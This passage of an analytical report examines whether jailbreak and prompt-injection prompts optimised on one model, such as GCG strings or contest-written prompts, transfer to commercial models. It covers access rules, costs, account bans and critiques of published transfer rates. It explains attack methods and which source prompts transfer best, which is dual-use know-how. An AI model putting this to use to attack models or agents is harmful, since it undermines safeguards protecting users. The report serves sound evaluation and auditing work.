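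The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. An expert with access to the weights could run gradient search on the target itself and would need prompt transfer only to save money. The regulation does not give other researchers these rights.

In June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the US government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order authorises no mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Taft in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Another firm, Pillsbury, notes that the access is subject to confidentiality, security and intellectual property protections.

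The level of access under the framework is still undisclosed. Neither firm's summary specifies whether "access" means outputs, token probabilities or weights. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the White House finalised the framework in August, with a focus on models' hacking abilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published the text by 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement in September with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

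Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits may reduce the need for prompt transfer if the auditors can run computations on the models rather than only query them.

### What an API user runs into

Most independent auditors have an ordinary paid account. Replaying ten strings on 100 requests, with 50 tries for each combination and 50 for each request without a string, produces 55,000 answers. At 500 tokens per answer and an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, the output costs $275. If the model also writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning per answer and the developer charges for them, the cost rises to about $1,900, which is still far less than the cost of a large gradient search.

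Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time, may be more of an obstacle. The auditor could finish the test in under a day at 50 requests a minute, but would need 55 days at 1,000 requests a day. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits can stop evaluators from getting statistically significant results. This problem is worst for rare failures, since an auditor needs about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000.

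Access to token probabilities would reduce the number of queries an auditor needs in some cases. If a failure depends on one particular token coming first, an auditor who can see that token's probability can read a 1-in-1,000 chance from a single query, while one who sees only the chosen text has to sample thousands of answers.

The developer may also change the model during the study. Suppose the target complies with 12% of plain requests when the auditor measures the baseline, but an update then raises this to 20%. If the target now complies with 30% of requests when a string is used, the auditor will calculate a gain of 18 percentage points, although the true gain on the new version is 10. Mixing the baseline queries with the replays, instead of running them separately, avoids most of this error. Mixing them doesn't help if the developer withdraws the model before the auditor finishes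 or before anyone else can repeat the test. The auditor may also be testing unknown filters along with the model.

### Bans and safe harbours

An auditor's replayed prompts can look just like a real attack, and the developer may respond by closing the account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers had lost accounts at many companies and that some worried about their job prospects there. The proposed remedy was a safe harbour, a voluntary promise by developers not to punish clearly defined good-faith research.

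Developers were slow to make that promise. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that organisations can adopt. CyberScoop reported that it builds on a roughly four-year-old US Justice Department policy of not seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account, and HackerOne's standard protects researchers only where the developer has adopted it.

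Signatories to the EU code agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to take no "legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing or publishing. Evaluators must follow certain rules, including the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The company also agrees not to train its models on the evaluators' prompts without permission, so a test is less likely to stop working because the developer has seen it. But the companies set the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so the agreement doesn't cover everyone with an ordinary account.

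Prompt transfer somewhat reduces the risk of a ban, because the search runs on the source model and only the replays reach the developer. Query-based search also sends the failed attempts to the developer, who then has many more chances to notice and close the account.

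## How often optimised token strings carry over

Replaying strings found on a source model is worthwhile only if enough of them work on the target. Published success rates range from under 1% to almost 90%. Most of that spread comes from differences between targets, but some comes from how researchers counted successes.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Jones and colleagues gave davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, a random sample of 100 three-token prompts that ARCA had found on GPT-2. Each prompt made GPT-2 produce a particular two-token toxic comment. Davinci-002 produced the identical comment for four prompts and the same first token for 50. The share of its outputs that were toxic was 20% according to the main text and 21% according to the appendix, which describes a manual inspection. Most of the toxic outputs were therefore worded differently from GPT-2's.

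Half of the prompts produced a matching first token on GPT-3, but only about a fifth produced toxic output. Since there were at most 21 toxic outputs, at least 29 of the 50 matching first tokens led to harmless text. Zou and colleagues later cited the experiment as showing that roughly half of the prompts transferred, but that figure counts only first-token matches.

The estimate of a fifth is also rough, because with 20 hits in 100 prompts, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 13% to 29%.

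A more serious problem is the lack of a baseline. The search excluded prompts that shared tokens with the output, but it could return abusive prompts, and often did. Jones and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen GPT-2 prompts from a similar run, and most contain a swear word or an insult. GPT-3 may well continue many abusive three-word fragments with more abuse, whether or not an optimiser found them. Other prompts were the start of a stock phrase. For example, GPT-2 continued "imposed the" with "death penalty", as any competent model of English might.

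A fair control would have been 100 unoptimised fragments with about as much swearing. Also, neither model had refusal training, so the prompts had no refusals to overcome.

### From Vicuna to commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues tried the same thing on chatbots that did refuse. They used GCG to look for strings that worked on 25 harmful requests at once. Two of the strings came from searches on the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Vicuna, an open chat model. A third came from a search on those two models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They also joined the three into one long string. Then they replayed the strings on 388 new requests, with these success rates in per cent:

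| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna strings | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco string | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three strings joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
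| Any of the four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Zou and colleagues report several headline rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The introduction gives "up to 84%" for both, a later summary gives 87.9% and 53.6% respectively, and the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%. In the table, a request counts as a success if any of four strings works, so the target has four chances to fail, compared with one in the baseline. A fairer comparison would have used four random strings. Repeating the plain request four times would not have helped, because the settings they used give the same answer every time.

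On GPT-4, the two short strings in the table individually raised the success rate by 21 and 27 points over the plain request, while all four strings together raised it by 39. The strings tended to work on the same requests. If they had succeeded independently, at least one of the three with published GPT-4 rates would have worked on about 65% of requests, but at least one of the four worked on only 46.9%. Each further string of this kind is therefore likely to add less than its own success rate suggests.

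Zou and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt from Google's PaLM 2 and counted a success if any of them was harmful. If every request were equally easy, a success rate of 31.7% would mean that each answer had a chance of just under 5% of being harmful. In the last row, up to 32 answers are counted per request. Comparing PaLM 2's 66% with GPT-4's 46.9% therefore gives little evidence of which model was more resistant.

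The strings did transfer to GPT-3.5. One string raised its compliance from 1.8% to 47.4%, a gain far too large for the counting to explain. But Claude 2 complied with only about eight of the 388 requests, even with four strings. Zou and colleagues thought a content filter in Claude's chat interface might have lowered its rate.

In the search on four models, transfer to the commercial targets improved during the first half of the 500 steps and then got worse, while the score on the source models levelled off. An auditor could therefore save strings from several points in the search and replay all of them, since the string with the best source score may not transfer best. Joining strings together raised the success rate on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the longer input and replied with a request for clarification.

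Many of the attempts that failed on GPT-3.5 came close to working. One of the researchers reworded the failed requests, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them to work.

Zou and colleagues suggested that the transfer rate to GPT-3.5 was high because Vicuna, the source model, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers and was therefore in some sense a copy of the target. Attacks on image classifiers transfer much better between models related in this way. Zou and colleagues proposed testing the idea by training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether transfer to those models improved. If they were right, the best-known transfer result came from an unusually favourable pair of models, and an auditor whose source model is unrelated to the target should expect a lower rate.

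### Targets that resisted

Meade and colleagues tested whether these strings worked on models in general. They repeated the search on three sets of source models from the earlier work: Vicuna 7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. They made three strings from each set and replayed them on 13 open models, including the sources. They used the same 25 requests for the search and the replay, which made the test easier to pass.

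The mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta. Since the study counts negative gains as zero, this implies that none of the strings raised the rate of harmful answers on those models.

These three models, and the other versions of them in the study, had gone through preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between answers to make a model more likely to give the preferred one. The rest of the 13 had been trained mainly to imitate example answers, and strings transferred to some of them. The strings from the Vicunas worked on Guanaco 7B, and two of the three source sets produced some transfer to MPT-7B-Chat. But OpenChat-3.5-7B also resisted, and it wasn't in the preference-optimised group, so the type of training doesn't fully explain which models resisted.

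A model that rarely gives harmful answers to plain requests can still be easy to break with optimised strings. Meade and colleagues trained a base version of Llama 2 to imitate the answers of Llama2-7B-Chat. On five sets of unsafe requests, the copy gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time on average and the original never did. Yet GCG broke the copy within a few steps, while breaking the original was slow and difficult. An auditor who chose replay targets by how often they refused plain requests would have treated the two models as equals.

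Meade and colleagues then optimised strings directly on the resistant models, to test whether strings that worked against one would work against the others. They tried six models individually and three pairs, and again found no consistent transfer. Strings optimised on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model didn't transfer to the 13-billion-weight one, or vice versa.

That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because the strings barely worked on their own source and so had little effect to carry over. The three strings from direct searches on the 13-billion-weight model had a mean gain of four points there. Two of them gained nothing, so the third must have gained 12 points, or three requests out of 25. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much the two models have in common. It is better evidence that an auditor who searches a well-defended source for a day may find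 nothing worth replaying.

The broader result doesn't depend on those weak strings. Meade and colleagues made 63 strings from 21 sets of source models. Even the most successful set for each target produced almost no gain on Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-beta. Strings from other models often worked on Koala-7B and on Saferpaca, a model trained with some added safety examples.

### Why both results can be right

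A few well-tested exceptions are enough to refute the claim that optimised strings transfer to all or nearly all models, but they don't refute a measurement of transfer to GPT-3.5. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and wrote that their results did not contradict the earlier ones, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. OpenAI may have defended GPT-4 against such strings by then, because Zou and colleagues had shown their findings to OpenAI and other developers before publication. The two teams also judged answers differently.

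The results for Llama 2 are harder to reconcile. Zou and colleagues named Llama-2-Chat among the open models on which their strings worked, but Meade and colleagues found no gain on the 7-billion-weight version. For open models, Zou and colleagues reported the best of three strings rather than the average, but that can't explain the difference, because the best string in the later study also gained nothing. The difference might come from how answers were judged. In the earlier study they were judged by looking for stock refusal phrases, according to Meade and colleagues, who call this method brittle. A refusal in unusual words could therefore have counted as a success. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless, and cut answers off at 64 tokens, so they could have missed harm that appeared later in an answer. The requests also differed, and each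 team ran only a few searches.

Meade and colleagues claim that, for models with preference training, GCG does not reliably find strings that transfer consistently. By "reliably" they mean in most runs of the search, and by "consistently" they mean to most other models. They don't claim that no such strings exist, and a better search algorithm or a luckier run could still find one. For an auditor, though, the chance that a typical run produces a useful string matters more than whether one exists.

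### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments mostly found low transfer rates, except between related models. Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 strings for each of four small or older open models, running a separate search for every string. They tested some of the strings from Llama 3.2, with 1 billion weights, on Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion, and vice versa. They left out requests that the target would answer without a string, so every success was due to the string. Qwen's strings very rarely worked on Llama 3.2, the more resistant of the two models. Llama's strings worked more often on Qwen.

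Some of that difficulty arises even when the model stays the same. In a test on Llama 3.2 alone, Ball and colleagues paired 2,000 ordinary GCG strings with 20 requests and got 552 successes out of 40,000 pairs, or 1.4%. Each string had been optimised on a single request, and most were of little use on any other. Zou and colleagues had optimised each of their strings on 25 requests, which makes their higher rates less surprising.

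*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) gives somewhat higher figures for older targets. Strings that worked on 9% of requests to Llama 2 worked on 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 17% for GPT-4. The paper attributes this to weaknesses the models share. But these are raw success rates. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests without any string, so much of the 17% could be ordinary compliance.

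Two other teams studied prompt injection, in which an attacker slips in an instruction that competes with those of the model's operator or user. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, adapted GCG to override an operator's instructions. One task was to get a chatbot to discuss the moon landing when it was supposed to know nothing after 1950. They made 30 strings for each of five tasks on the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, where the strings succeeded 58.69% of the time. The rate fell to 20.66% on Qwen 2 and 0.66% on GPT-4o-mini, which would be a single success among the 150 strings.

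According to the paper's text, the strings' success rate fell from 58.6% to 5.55% on Llama 3.1, but its table lists 6.66% for Llama 3.1 and 5.55% for Llama 3. With either figure, the strings lost about nine-tenths of their success.

Li and colleagues included GCG to compare it with their own method, so they had no particular reason to get the best results from it. Both target models were open to this kind of manipulation, though. Prompts that the team assembled from pieces of hand-written attacks, without further optimisation, succeeded 44.4% of the time on Llama 3.1 and 23.2% on GPT-4o-mini. General resistance to such attacks therefore doesn't explain why the GCG strings failed nearly every time.

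The most recent of these experiments tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and online banking. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, hid instructions in material that an agent would read while doing another task for its user. Each instruction was in plain English, with 15 optimised tokens before it and 15 after. Software checked whether the agent had carried out the unwanted action, such as sending an email, so the results didn't depend on a judge.

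They ran GCG on the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 and replayed the results on seven other models. Some strings came from a search on one task, and others from a search on 18 tasks at once. The success rates were:

| Model | Strings from one task | Strings from many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
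| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

Strings optimised on a single task kept about 40% of their original success rate when moved to a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, while strings optimised on many tasks kept about 76%. Each search on many tasks took about 22 GPU-hours instead of 1.5, but these searches seem a better choice for an auditor who plans to use the strings on other models.

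Two differences between the tests may explain why strings transferred within the Qwen family but not between the two sizes of Llama 2. In the Qwen test, Hofer and colleagues replayed only strings that had worked at least once on the source model, whereas many of the Llama 2 strings had never worked on any model. They were also trying to make an agent follow a planted instruction, not answer a request that its developers had trained it to refuse. An auditor would normally discard strings that fail on the source too, so the Qwen rates are the more useful guide to what a replay between related models might achieve.

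The selection makes the drop from source to target look somewhat steeper than it was, because some strings will have passed the test on the source by luck, which inflates only the source rate. Across the full set of tasks, GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B only about 23% of the time with strings from one task.

The table also gives raw rates, with no baseline for each target. On the source model, planting the instruction without optimised tokens worked about a quarter of the time in a messaging setting, a fifth of the time in banking, and almost never in the other two settings, for an average of about 11%. If the larger Qwen models followed the instruction alone equally often, the optimised tokens would account for roughly half to two-thirds of the success on those models.

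Hofer and colleagues also found that choosing replacement tokens at random worked about as well on the source model as choosing them with gradients. GCG may therefore have been a weak search method for this task, and a better one might produce strings that transfer more often. The commercial models tested date from 2025, and newer ones could be more or less susceptible.

If each string had a 2% chance of working on such a target, an auditor would need to replay about 150 different strings for a 95% chance of at least one working. At 1.5 GPU-hours per search, finding them would take about 225 GPU-hours, plus the time spent on searches that failed on the source.

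## How often readable prompts carry over to recent models

Prompts in ordinary language have generally carried over to recent models more often than optimised token strings. In one 2026 test of about 2,700 such prompts, the share that worked ranged from 2.5% to 53%, depending on the model. People or language models can write these prompts without access to a model's weights, so an auditor can develop them on any model that answers queries, including a closed one.

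Few experiments compare readable and unreadable prompts on equal terms. In tests by Li and colleagues, prompts assembled from hand-written attacks did far better on GPT-4o-mini than GCG strings. But these readable prompts did not come from a search on a source model, so the result is little evidence of how well readable prompts found that way transfer. Two public competitions and two automated studies provide better evidence.

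### The 2025 competition and its replay benchmark

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest to make AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan AI, which hosts such contests, ran it with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents powered by 22 models, across 44 scenarios, such as a medical clerk that must not reveal other patients' records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The organisers report an average of 12.7%, but they divided by user sessions instead of attempts. Both are direct success rates, since participants could see an agent's responses and revise their prompts.

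The organisers then built a benchmark for replay, Agent Red Teaming (ART). They used a stricter automatic judge to remove doubtful prompts, then took up to five successful ones for each pairing of model and scenario. This left 4,700 prompts, or about 107 per scenario, which they ran on 19 models. The models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios when given one prompt per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios when given ten.

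These percentages are shares of scenarios with at least one hit, so they rise with the number of prompts just as they would with repeated tries. But the rise rules out the possibility that each model always failed in some scenarios and was safe in the rest.

Some of the hits on models that had been in the contest are not transfer. About five of the 107 prompts in each scenario had originally worked on the model under test, and a run of 100 prompts would almost certainly include some of them. Every hit on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini was a transfer, because neither had been in the contest. The organisers found that the prompts worked well on both.

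They also compiled a table of transfer rates from each source model to each target. Prompts that had beaten the more resistant models tended to work widely, and those that had beaten OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred especially well. Models from the same developer tended to fail on the same prompts. The easiest targets, such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, failed on prompts from nearly every source model. The result for o3 needs some caution because the organisers added the model late, after participants had practised on others, so the prompts that beat it may have been unusually polished.

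The way the organisers replayed participants' multi-turn attacks may have made transfer easier. They gave the target the earlier conversation, including the source model's replies, and had it produce only the final response. The target therefore saw a conversation that had already been moving towards what the attacker wanted. An auditor can do the same through an API that accepts past messages, but usually not in a chat app.

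Some successes were also dubious. One agent was counted as speaking French, which its rules forbade, after repeating a single French word that resembles an English one. The stricter judge probably removed many such cases from the benchmark, but not all.

Running the models for the transfer experiments cost about $1,000, while the prizes for finding the prompts totaled $171,800. An auditor who can reuse someone else's prompts therefore avoids most of the expense. Some prompts also need little adaptation. One template, with only the task changed, produced violations in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

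### Hidden instructions in 2026

Gray Swan ran another contest on prompt injections hidden in outside content, such as emails, web pages and code. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The direct success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

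An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official success rate. An auditor who cares only about what the agent does would use the higher figure.

For the replay, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful prompts, with at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario. They ran each prompt once on the 13 models and on two new ones, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. Models that cannot process images, including both versions of Kimi K2, got 2,449 of the prompts. Each model's test included the prompts that had originally succeeded on it, and the last column below shows how many.

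| Target | Replay success rate | Prompts that came from this model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% | 276 |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | 51% | 315 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 344 |
| Kimi K2 | 35% | 0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 30% | 211 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 44 |

The replay rates are far higher than the direct rates because every prompt in the replay set had already worked on at least one model, while the direct rates include all the failed attempts.

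Counting the prompts that came from a model in its own success rate matters little for Qwen. Even if all 276 of Qwen's own prompts had worked on it again, the other prompts would still have succeeded about 48% of the time. It matters more for Opus, whose 2.5% success rate is about 67 hits. At least half of the 44 prompts that came from Opus worked on it again, which leaves at most 45 hits from the other 2,635 prompts, or 1.7%.

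The results by source show a sharper version of the asymmetry seen in 2025. The 44 prompts that had worked on Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Prompts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked 12% to 69% of the time. Those from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other target except Opus, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time. In the opposite direction, prompts from Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5, and never on Opus.

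Dziemian and colleagues suggest that prompts able to overcome strong safety training exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That is plausible, but the contest could have produced some of this pattern anyway. Participants could refine a prompt on easier models before trying it on a harder one, so a prompt that beat Opus may already have worked on several others. The sample is also small, and with 44 prompts, a measured rate of 44% is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 58%. The range would be wider if a few people wrote most of the prompts, which is possible because the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of activity in the contest.

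Chance also affects the comparison. Many prompts failed when rerun on the model they had first worked on, so a failure on another model does not always mean that the two models differ. If a prompt works on its source model only 60% of the time, a 45% success rate on another model is a fairly small drop.

Readable prompts from an easy source model had no obvious advantage in transferring to Sonnet 4.5. Human-written prompts that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Sonnet 4.5 about 1% of the time. Hofer and colleagues got under 2% on the same target with GCG strings from a much smaller Qwen model, though the tasks and scoring differed. The practical advantage of readable prompts may be that people can also develop them on resistant closed models, where gradient search is impossible without the developer's help.

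The contest made attacks easier than they usually are in practice. Participants saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any extra filters, and most of the models ran without reasoning. If an auditor replayed the same prompts on a finished product, fewer of them could work.

### Prompts that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios

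Dziemian and colleagues also report attacks that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They found these after the contest by grouping successful prompts with nearly identical text and counting the scenarios and models each group covered, not through the replay. The largest group contained 63 prompts, all by the same participant.

Pairing 21 scenarios with nine models gives 189 combinations, and 63 prompts can cover at most a third of them. The method also counts only successes, so the group would look the same if the participant had failed hundreds of times with similar prompts. The group shows that one approach can work in many combinations with small changes, but not how likely it is to work in a new one.

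### Automated attacks

Automated methods can produce readable prompts much faster than a contest can. In *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 13 of these methods. They generated prompts against four source models and replayed them on three open targets with 3 billion to 27 billion weights. The best method had an average transfer rate of 43.4%, and the average across all 13 was about 22%.

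The best method that uses only readable wording reached 35.8%. The best method overall is a hybrid that also uses optimised tokens, so its result is not evidence for readable prompts alone. None of the 13 methods relies purely on an optimised string, so the survey cannot show whether readable prompts or optimised strings transfer better.

Success on three fairly small open models may not extend to stronger ones. In a separate test of the same methods on ten models, the hybrid succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, but only 5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

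Xu and colleagues also calculate a transfer ratio, which is the success rate on the target divided by the rate on the source. This ratio can be misleading when a method rarely succeeds on the source. One method has the highest average ratio, 2.62, but a transfer rate of only 11.4%. Its direct success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the four sources, was 2.5%. A rate of 11.4% on a weaker target would give a ratio of 4.6 for that pair, and a few such pairs can raise the average a lot. The transfer rate is more useful to an auditor who wants to know how many hits to expect.

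In November, *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported replaying prompts from a single source model, the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, on 45 models. A model trained to write attack prompts first wrote them in ordinary language. An optimiser then altered part of each prompt and added 20 tokens at the front, so the final text was only partly readable. The replay rates below are averages over two versions of the optimiser. The middle column shows how often the prompts worked before optimisation.

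| Target | Before optimisation | Replay after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not reported | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not reported | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Not reported | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | Not reported | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reported | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not reported | 47.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | 34.5% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| Yi-6B | 33.8% | 56.3% |
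| OpenChat 3.6 8B | 10.2% | 67.7% |

The search on Qwen raised the written prompts' success rate by 22.5 percentage points on Yi-6B, an older open model. It added almost nothing on Llama 3.2 11B and slightly reduced success on GLM-4-9B. Without the same baseline for the closed models, we can't tell how much of the 20.8% on Sonnet 4.5 came from the search and how much from the written prompts themselves.

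Wu and colleagues also ran the optimiser directly on each open model, starting from the same written prompts. On 17 of the 36 open targets, the prompts from Qwen2.5-14B did better on average than those optimised on the target itself. On OpenChat 3.6 8B, the rate was 67.7% for the transferred prompts and 24.6% for the directly optimised ones. Direct optimisation should have the advantage, so the optimiser may have worked poorly on many of these models. If so, the comparison makes transfer look better than it would against a stronger direct search.

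The optimiser version that did worse on the source model, Qwen2.5-14B (48.4% against 71.6%), transferred better to all 45 targets. On Sonnet 4.5 it succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the other version.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

Claude Opus 4.5 has an attack success rate of 0.5% in the 2026 contest, 2.5% in the contest's replay and 17.5% in the November study. These figures measure different things, so they do not conflict. The first covers all attempts by participants, many of whom were beginners or were trying out half-formed ideas. The second covers only prompts that had already worked somewhere. The third comes from a chat test in which the model had to avoid harmful answers, with no agent or hidden instructions.

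Which of two models is more resistant can depend on the test. Gemini 3 Pro was much more resistant than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the contest's replay, at 16% against 45%. In the November study it was less resistant, at 47.5% against 36.2%. Google may have improved the newer model's handling of hidden instructions without making it better at refusing harmful requests. The different prompts and scoring could also explain the reversal.

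Testing only prompts that worked on the source can change the transfer rate more than any difference between models. Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 prompts, and 30 of them work on the source. If nine of those 30 also work on the target, along with 19 of the 970 that failed on the source, the transfer rate is 30% for the 30 selected prompts and 2.8% for all 1,000. The competition organisers replayed only prompts that had succeeded on the source. Xu and colleagues seem to have included prompts that failed on the source, since they give such prompts as a reason some methods did better on the target.

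The judges differed as well. In most scenarios of the 2026 contest, software checked whether the agent had taken a specific action. In the November study, a classifier judged whether the answer was unsafe without seeing the request. The number of tries ranged from one run per prompt in the 2026 replay to as many as 100 prompts per scenario in ART.

Comparing these methods would require running them on the same requests and targets, with the same judge and number of tries, and selecting the prompts by the same rule. Without that, we can't tell from the survey's 43% whether its best method transfers better than the prompts that got 20.8% on Sonnet 4.5, or worse than those that got 53% on Qwen3 VL. Readable prompts have produced many more hits on commercial models than the GCG strings of 2025 did, but the size of their advantage is unclear.

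The newest closed models in these four studies are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released in late 2025. The rates measured on them are a poor guide to models from the second half of 2026, partly because developers may have trained newer models against the same attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the prompts that had worked against its models. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, can contain more recent attack results, but an auditor has to check how the testers got them. For example, the card for Opus 4.5 includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. If an attacker adapts its prompts to the model being tested, the result is a direct success rate, not a transfer rate.

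## Why prompts carry over and how to choose a source model

Two language models from different developers can fail on the same prompt even if they share no weights. One explanation is that developers train their models on similar text for similar purposes, so the models respond similarly to many inputs even if they work differently inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) formalized this idea with a small proof in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* and then tested it on real models.

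### Two networks that compute the same function

The proof is about very simple networks. Each one turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers, its representation φ(x), and combines them using a list of weights w to get a single output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. To make a second network, scramble the representation with an invertible matrix Q and adjust the weights to compensate:

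φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w′ = Qᵀw

Q and Q⁻¹ cancel out, so w′ · φ′(x) = w · φ(x) for every x. The two networks give the same output for every input, so an input altered to make one fail makes the other fail in the same way.

Now suppose an attacker can add the same perturbation d directly to each network's internal representation. The first network's output changes by w · d, but the second's changes by w · (Qd). For example, suppose the first network represents an input as (3, 4) and uses the weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. The second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, as (4, 3), and uses the weights (0, 1), so its output is also 3. Adding (1, 0) to both representations raises the first output to 4 and leaves the second at 3.

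Gupta and colleagues also worked out what happens on average if Q is a random rotation or reflection. The most damaging perturbation of a given length points in the same direction as w. In the second network, its effect is a fraction R of the original effect, where R is the cosine of the angle between w and a random direction. R is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the perturbation pushes the second network the wrong way. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is about

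√(2 / (πH))

With H = 4,096, which is common in models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this is 1.2%. The chance of keeping at least a tenth of the original effect is less than three in a billion.

Separately trained language models compute different functions, so a string that works on Qwen can fail on GPT-5. If the source and target computed the same function, differences in their internal representations wouldn't matter to an auditor, because a text prompt is an input. The proof doesn't establish how often two different functions share a failure. Gupta and colleagues assume that similar training produces similar functions, and only replay experiments can show how far that is true for a given pair of models.

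### Perturbing language models from the inside

To test the other half of the argument, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that an optimiser inserts where the embeddings of ordinary tokens would go. The numbers need not match any real token, so nobody could type a soft prompt into a chat window. The team optimised soft prompts of 80 embeddings to make models comply with harmful requests, then inserted them into other models with the same H. Across eight models in three size groups, the soft prompts almost never worked on any model except their source. Their success on the source also varied a lot from run to run, which limits what we can conclude from the experiment.

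Soft prompts did carry over between closely related models. The team fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on three datasets and saved four versions from each run, which gave 13 models including the original. Soft prompts from one model consistently worked on the others, often as well as on the source.

Cosine similarity separated related from unrelated models more clearly than centred kernel alignment (CKA) did. The average cosine between two models' representations of the same text was above 0.9 for any two of the 13 relatives and below 0.05 for unrelated models, meaning those developed independently. CKA, which compares two models by which texts each represents as similar to one another, was above 0.99 for the relatives but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the unrelated models, so some unrelated pairs were nearly identical by this measure.

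The measures disagree because rotating a model's whole representation leaves CKA unchanged. If Q is a rotation, the two networks in the proof have a CKA of exactly 1, but soft prompts fail to carry over between them. A rotation doesn't affect whether ordinary prompts carry over, so an auditor who wants to predict prompt transfer should prefer a measure that rotations don't change.

### Why attack images failed to carry over

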